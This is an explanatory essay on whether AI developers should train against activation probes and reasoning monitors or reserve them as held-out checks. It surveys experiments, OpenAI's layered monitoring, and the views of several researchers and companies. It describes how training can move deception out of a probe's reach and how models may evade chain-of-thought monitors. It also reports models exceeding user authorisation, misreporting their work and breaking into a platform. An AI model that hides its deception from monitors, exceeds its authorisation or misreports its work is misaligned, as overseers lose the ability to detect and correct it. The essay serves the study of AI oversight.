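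The rule is hard to apply because there is no standard way to measure how similar two detectors are. Two probes can use different data and layers but still respond to the same style of writing. A developer can test the second probe on cases that the first one misses, but these are scarce. In the example, it takes 100 known deceptive models to find 10 such cases. Even if the second probe catches 9 of the 10, its true rate on cases of this kind could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Researchers can produce more cases by training models to deceive, though planted deception may be easier to detect than deception that arose by itself.

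A comparison of two probes made before training may also become outdated. The probes might make independent mistakes on the original model, but training on the first could change activations that both read. The developer would therefore need to train some models on the first probe, determine by some other method which of them still deceive, and count how many of those the second probe catches.

Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, and Neel Nanda disagreed about how much to rely on held-out measures. In an exchange reproduced in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Schoen argued that the central issue is whether a held-out detector exists. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for concealed problems in the chain of thought and then in the internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the internals may have become misleading,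 and the developer has no deeper measure left to check.

Nanda answered that interpretability is a collection of techniques, some of which may keep working when others fail. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also fail while probes for others keep working. He conceded that the whole collection might be fragile. His answer is a reason to look for measures that fail separately, but it doesn't show that today's measures do.

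### Fitting a new probe after training

A developer who has trained on a probe can fit a new one to the finished model. If training only moved the information about honesty to a different direction in the activations, the new probe can still detect it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz tested toxicity probes on Gemma and concluded that a collection of held-out probes adds little when the developer can fit new ones. However, their newly fitted probe did worst after training that had used no probe.

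Nanda expects a new probe to work after training against a frozen one, but he is more worried about refitting the probe throughout training, for example every 100 steps. In the earlier example of a layer with two activations, a frozen probe that reads only the first stops having much effect once that activation is low. A refitted probe would pick up the information in the second activation, and training would then push against that as well. If this continues for long enough, either the model stops lying or neither activation reveals the lie. Nanda acknowledges refitting would probably make the training more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it.

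Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen tested both methods in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They tried to make two small models less willing to help with harmful requests, and a larger one, Qwen3-14B, more honest. At each training step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored the activations, and gradients passed through the probe into the model. The researchers kept the probe frozen in one version, continued fitting it from its current weights after every step in a second, and replaced it after every step with a new probe fitted from scratch in a third.

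Frozen probes failed in the harmfulness experiments. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together across the probe's fixed boundary while remaining separate from each other. Continuously updated probes reduced harmful compliance substantially. They also raised Qwen's honesty on MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to lie, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. General ability hardly changed. The harmfulness result was less clear-cut, since the models rarely refused outright and part of the improvement came from broken text, especially in Mistral 7B.

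The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with continuous updates. For harmfulness, these probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, they had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes also recovered the harmfulness signal in models trained with frozen probes or with probes refitted from scratch. These results are the most direct evidence so far against Nanda's worry.

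This evidence doesn't settle the matter. The runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and a KL penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour. The AUC figures come from the best layer for each model, and when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch throughout training, some later layers did become harder to read. In the main test, the researchers tried the new probes on prepared examples of harmful or dishonest text. A model may represent such text clearly when reading it but represent its own lies differently. On MASK, a new probe fitted on other data was not very reliable even before training, with an AUC of 0.73 in the original Qwen model, and training lowered this only slightly, to 0.69 or 0.72.

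Training can make some information in a model's activations hard to read if it directly targets that result. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model so that a probe could no longer detect from its activations whether the model was being tested. The probe's accuracy fell towards chance at about half the full training pressure, but the model's sycophancy stayed near its maximum for most of the range and collapsed only at about full pressure. The probe measured whether the model was being tested, not whether it was sycophantic, so the result shows that unreadable activations are possible, but not that refitted honesty probes would produce them.

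Refitting the probe may matter much less when its score enters only the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic refitting during reinforcement learning made little difference to how honest the models became. This fits the earlier gradient argument, since a reward term doesn't directly optimize the activations and so leaves less for a refitted probe to correct.

Even a successful new probe is a weaker check than one the developer never used. It needs examples with reliable labels, and if these come from the data used to fit the training probe, both probes may make the same mistakes. It also can't show that the model has stopped lying in ways that neither set of examples contains. A developer can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by setting aside a separate batch of labelled conversations before training begins and using it only to fit and test the final probe.

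### Testing an earlier version

The proposal to run evaluations on an earlier version of the model avoids the need for a new probe. The developer would finish all other training, save a copy of the model, and then train on internal measures in a single final round, so that habits the probe misses can't build up. It would run its evaluations on the saved copy, where the measures still work, and treat the final model as no more trustworthy than that copy. The developer would also make the copy as widely available as the final model so that others could test it.

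Whether the saved copy's results apply to the final model depends on what the last round of training does. Suppose the saved copy lies in 100 of 1,000 test conversations and the probe flags 90 of those lies. After training on the probe, the final model gets no flags. If that training added no lies, the final model lies in at most 100 conversations, but the saved copy's results can't show whether the 90 flagged lies became honest replies or lies that the probe misses.

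A good result for the saved copy is therefore more useful than a bad one. If the copy almost never lies and the final round is short, the final model is probably also honest. If the copy lies often, the company again needs a measure it hasn't trained on, this time to find out whether the last round solved the problem.

Even the upper limit no longer holds if the last round introduces new faults, as narrow fine-tuning and strong activation penalties did in the experiments described earlier. The company should at least compare the two versions on ordinary behavioural tests and investigate any difference the training wasn't meant to cause.

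After release, a company might also run the saved copy alongside the final model on important work, watching the copy for signs of bad intentions and relying on the final model to behave somewhat better. This would work only if the company shut down both versions when the copy misbehaved. The person who proposed this doubted that a company would do so and was unsure whether the idea was worth adopting.

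### Whether the reserve is worth protecting

Ordinary training can severely damage a held-out probe. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, the AUC of general deception probes had fallen from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, although a new probe fitted to the task could still detect the bad behaviour perfectly. A developer may therefore seem to gain little by keeping the probe out of training.

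Developers can check for this sort of damage by running the held-out probe on known honest and dishonest examples at each stage of training, and can refit it or reset its threshold when its accuracy falls. These examples test only whether the probe still works on familiar cases. Still, a held-out probe that does well on them deserves more trust than an equally accurate probe used for training, because training on a probe tends to preserve the lies it misses, while ordinary training has no particular tendency to do so.

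A more basic doubt, which Nanda shares, is whether current detectors are good enough to be worth keeping out of training. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) believe interpretability could become a proper form of evaluation, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures. They find that none of the four families of methods they consider, including probing, yet meets all three standards.

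A measure can appear to work without measuring the right thing. In one of their examples, a neuron activates whenever a translation model chooses a masculine Spanish word for a doctor, and every doctor in the data is male. The neuron may represent the profession, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it may just represent a male person. Only examples that separate the two can show which it represents. An honesty probe likewise needs to be tested on honest replies that sound evasive and lies that sound frank before a company can rely on it to approve a release.

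Those who favour reserving internal measures for evaluation reply that if training on them becomes normal while they are poor, companies may find it hard to stop once better ones exist. Schoen expects developers to assume that a useful training method is harmless unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and he thinks this is the wrong way round. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test whether a method causes concealment, and he calls this a high priority. He thinks those researchers would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose, or that the measure it damages was useful. Schoen and Nanda disagree mainly about who should have to produce the evidence before a company adopts a method.

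A held-out measure also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a company trains are deceptive. Training on a probe reduces this to 4, but the probe can't detect any of those 4, so the company releases them all. If the company reserves the probe instead, all 10 remain deceptive and the probe catches 9. If the company withholds a share a of the models it catches, the number of deceptive models it releases is

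10 − 9a

Holding the probe in reserve gives a better result only if this number is below 4, which requires the company to act on more than two thirds of correct alarms. A company that expects commercial pressure to override most alarms might do less harm by training on the probe. The comparison would also change if training on the probe made the remaining deceptive models more dangerous, for instance by removing early signs that would have prompted an investigation.

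A company with several dissimilar measures could divide them between these uses. One participant in the debate would train on almost none of them, use some to compare training methods, and reserve the most expensive and reliable ones for detecting whether alignment is failing. He would train on more only if there were a great many measures and their mistakes were not strongly correlated. A company with a single trusted honesty probe can't do this, and any use of the probe in training weakens its only check.

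## What AI companies say they do

OpenAI has published guidelines against training on a model's reasoning text, and uses activation probes to monitor its models. Goodfire promotes training on measurements of a model's internals. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known statements are individuals' personal views, which should not be taken as company policy.

### Graders that cannot see the reasoning

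OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change. The guidelines describe what the company considers good practice but don't guarantee that every run will follow it.

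One of OpenAI's guidelines is headed "Prevent training on chain-of-thought", according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under this guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

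A grader is the program or model that assigns the reward. Suppose that the model responds to a prompt x with reasoning z and then an output o, and that the grader sees only the output. The policy gradient is then

∇J = E[R(o) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(o|x, z))]

The reward R(o) doesn't depend directly on what the reasoning contains. If two attempts cheat in the same way but only one mentions it in the reasoning, both might get a reward of 1, and training wouldn't favor the one that leaves it out. Training would favor that one if a grader penalized mentions of cheating, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

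But the first term in the brackets still changes how likely the model is to write that reasoning again. Hiding the text from the grader therefore removes the direct incentive to conceal, but not the indirect effects, described earlier, of training on outputs.

The guideline is also narrower than the rule Mowshowitz proposed in 2025. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their training environments, and Mowshowitz lists analysis of earlier runs among the recommended measures. If engineers read the reasoning from one run, found a loophole and adjusted the grader for the next, the guideline as reported would allow it because no grader had read the reasoning, but Mowshowitz's rule would forbid it.

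A rule about what graders can read also doesn't limit how a developer uses activations, which would need a separate rule. A developer could hide the reasoning from every grader and still subtract a probe's score from the reward. This possibility isn't evidence that OpenAI does so.

### Probes as the first stage of monitoring

OpenAI described its use of activations in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post published on 18 August 2026. The month before, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models use tools.

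The new system begins with activation classifiers, which OpenAI defines as "detectors that inspect a model's internal activity". They run at every token the model samples and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

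OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, used tools for any purpose.

By August 2026, OpenAI was therefore running detectors on activations during its training runs. It doesn't say in the post whether it also trains on the detectors' scores by including them in the reward. It says it is improving its reward models to "better detect and discourage unsafe behavior", but doesn't connect them to the activation classifiers. The post gives no basis for placing the company on either side of the dispute over training.

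Alarms can lead engineers to pause a run and repair a task, so a company that wanted a fully independent check before release would need a measure they had not used to manage the run.

OpenAI described a changed version of the system on 29 October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. Activation probes are now "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit, in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, reports that OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that causes false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.

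The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how many bad cases the probe misses in real traffic, which isn't labelled the way examples in laboratory experiments are. If the later layers find 10 bad cases in a random 5% of the activity the probe passed, OpenAI can estimate that the probe missed about 200 in total. This estimate is too low if the later layers also miss bad cases.

NDTV Profit also reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer because of the "sensitivity of the probes". In the August description, by contrast, the classifiers were the first stage for such training runs as well. The stated reason could mean that the probes flagged so much of this activity that they saved the reviewer little work. If a filter passes on 80% of what it reads, sending everything to the next layer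 gives that layer only a quarter more to read and avoids the filter's misses.

The change concerns who reads the activity first, and it doesn't show whether any probe contributes to a reward. One section of the October post is headed "Monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion", so OpenAI does treat concealment as a danger to its monitors.

### If reasoning text becomes less informative

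OpenAI's research suggests that the company may come to depend more on activations. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI introduced tests of how well a monitor can use reasoning text. It said that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worried that changes to the training procedure, the data or simply the size of models could weaken this ability.

Its researchers reached a firmer conclusion on 10 November 2026 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can do this can leave out the steps a monitor would look for. The second is controllability, or how much a model can control what its reasoning text contains.

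Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent they "will become harder to monitor through their CoT".

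Hiding the reasoning from graders can't prevent all of this, because better text prediction and a new architecture don't involve a grader. The researchers say a monitor can also examine actions and activations, but actions often reveal a problem only after it has happened. If reasoning text does become less useful, activation probes will be more valuable as a check, and a company will lose more if training makes them unreliable. It will also have a stronger motive to train on them, because its text-based checks will find fewer faults to correct.

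Reasoning text is still prominent in OpenAI's stated release process. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it evaluates monitorability "during training and before deployment". Its example of a more monitorable model is one that writes down its intention to cheat. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before public release.

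OpenAI has shown that it will act on a bad result. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Mowshowitz recounts from press reports, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went beyond what users had authorised. The company hoped to return to the same base model and run reinforcement learning again, rather than make small corrections until the model passed. But the reported faults were in the model's behaviour, and a team may find it harder to cancel a release when the only evidence of a problem is a probe's output.

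### Assessors inside OpenAI

Most of this evidence is OpenAI's description of itself. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these agreements.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess a set of claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Apollo will have access to unreleased models, versions saved during training, selected training data and records of interventions in training. Such records could show whether a reward ever depended on a probe's score or a model's reasoning, which an outsider can't establish from the finished model alone.

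Apollo plans to publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

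Goodfire, which advocates training on internal measures, will have its researchers analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This stated task does not require OpenAI to use Goodfire's measurements in a loss or a reward.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The idea of reserving interpretability for testing is closely associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, his April 2025 essay, discusses using interpretability as a test set for alignment. Goodfire treats the essay as the main statement of the position it has to answer. Amodei published it under his own name, so it is good evidence of his thinking but not a commitment about what Anthropic's training runs include.

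After Goodfire's essay came out in February 2026, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. He considered its uses there experimental and "non-load-bearing", meaning that the case for releasing a model did not depend on them. This is one researcher's judgement of a competitor, and such practices can change with each new model. If he was right, Anthropic was already using interpretability in its release audits then, but not yet as the decisive check that supporters of reserving it for evaluation have in mind.

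Redwood Research reported that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against reasoning text by accident, and took this as a sign of inadequate processes. A stated policy is therefore more convincing when a company also describes the technical controls that enforce it and reports any breaches.

Google's clearest documented use of activations is in its deployed probes that detect misuse, which Kramár and colleagues described in January 2026. Their use doesn't show whether Google would allow similar scores in training.

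Nanda's defence of training on internals is also his personal view. He wants researchers to study the method but says he doesn't know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm. He considers it an ordinary area of safety research, and points out that he, FAR.AI and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme have all worked on it. Their experiments show that people connected to these organisations take the idea seriously, but not how the companies train their main models.

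### Goodfire's division between training and testing

Goodfire argues for using interpretability in training partly because the usual process is slow. A developer trains a model, evaluates it, adjusts the data or the reward, and tries again. Goodfire compares this to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its effects along the way. A developer who read the model's internals during training could see what the model was learning and correct it immediately.

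Goodfire also argues that present methods waste most of what an expert can tell a model. A reviewer might write a paragraph explaining what is wrong with a reply, but ordinary training reduces it to a preference or a single number. The company's intentional design programme aims to use the whole explanation to change specific parts of the model. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come in the later stages of training, when the model has formed most of its internal structure.

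Goodfire acknowledges that training on interpretability signals creates "a real tension" with using interpretability as an independent check. It suggests that developers "use one set of interpretability techniques to train, and a different set to test". This division is natural because the two jobs have different budgets. A training tool runs continually, so it must be cheap, while a developer can afford one slow, thorough examination before release. A method that costs $1 per reply would cost $10,000 for a test of 10,000 replies, but $10 million for a training run with 10 million.

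In Goodfire's example, sparse autoencoders and similar tools would guide training. Testers would have plenty of time and would use activation oracles and AI agents that do interpretability research. Goodfire expects the testers' tools to test the model better because they are more flexible. A sparse autoencoder can describe a model only as a combination of separate directions. If training moved some information into a form that doesn't fit this description, a more flexible tool might still find it.

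Dividing the tools between training and evaluation works only if the two sets fail in different ways, and Goodfire concedes that there may be a limit to how different they can be. The most successful methods so far share an assumption about how models represent information. If training changed the model so that this assumption became false, it could weaken them all. Activation oracles are trained networks, so like probes, they need reliable examples to learn from.

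Goodfire describes its solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing "before being allowed anywhere near a frontier training run". Much of the essay's optimism depends on how capable its writer expects interpretability agents to become. The company's hallucination experiment doesn't test whether training on one family of tools leaves another family reliable, as the proposed division requires.

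Goodfire's critics worried more about its customers than about its experiments. One suspected that Goodfire would sell frontier AI companies help with training on internals, and asked where else its investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from. Nanda replied that, from his conversations with Goodfire, he was fairly sure this wasn't its main plan. He thought that scientific discoveries might be lucrative enough, or that the company could serve customers who train their own models. The critic was relieved but wanted to see who the customers would be.

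### The cost of adoption

Nanda was not worried about immediate harm, partly because frontier companies have highly optimised training systems. He expected that changing them to use model internals would be "such a massive pain" that companies would do it only for large gains and with strong internal support. He said he would be very surprised to see it in frontier training in the near future.

A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes training on a probe simple, because the developer can run the model, apply the probe to the activations and add the result to the reward. Nanda accepted that this version would be only "fairly annoying" and described two ways to do it. The developer could apply the probe while the model writes, which requires the text-generation software to expose the activations. Or the developer could run each finished reply through the model again, which is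 easier to build but takes extra computing time.

In another reply, a commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most, arguing that a probe uses so little memory and computation that it should hardly affect the rest of the system. Nanda still expected resistance, because training is delicate and a failure is very expensive. He thought refitting the probe during training would be much harder, since it adds an unusual operation in the middle of a run, but the commenter thought it "not that bad". Nanda then weakened his own case by noting that probes resemble the reward models companies have already used.

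OpenAI's August post supports the lower estimate. If its classifiers ran at every sampled token during reinforcement learning, the company had already built the first of Nanda's two options, and adding the score to the reward would be a comparatively small change. OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the process being monitored, but that includes the computation-heavy investigators, so a probe alone should use far less.

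The October change suggests a different obstacle. A probe too sensitive to be a useful filter in frontier training would also make a poor penalty, because it would penalise a lot of acceptable behaviour and no later stage would correct its false alarms.

Reward terms are likely to come before loss penalties or repeated refitting, because they require the fewest changes to the training system. Nanda guesses that companies could train on a model's internals to improve ordinary skills, such as writing code without needless error handling, with little damage to later audits. He is more concerned about using internals to make a model safe, and thinks that training against reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect.

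If these estimates are right, a company that saw a clear benefit could start using probe rewards in the time it takes to develop a single model. No one has publicly demonstrated such a benefit at frontier scale, since the published experiments with probe rewards used small models. A company that wants to keep its probes as an independent check can't rely on engineering difficulty to prevent training on them, so it would need an explicit rule.

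| Company | Signal | Stated use | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Activations | First stage of monitoring, including reinforcement learning with tools | *Pacing model development* | 18 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reasoning text | Automated graders should not see it in reinforcement learning | *Towards safety cases*, as reported by The Indian Express | 28 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Activations | "Layer 0" of monitoring, which frontier reinforcement learning runs skip | *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, as reported by NDTV Profit | 29 October 2026 |
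| OpenAI | Reasoning and actions | Monitorability evaluated during training and before deployment | *Managing frontier AI risk* | 18 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability in general | Test set for alignment, in the chief executive's own essay | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Activations | Detecting misuse of Gemini in deployment | *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | January 2026 |
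| Goodfire | Activations and other internals | Guiding training, with different tools proposed for testing | *Intentionally designing the future of AI* | February 2026 |
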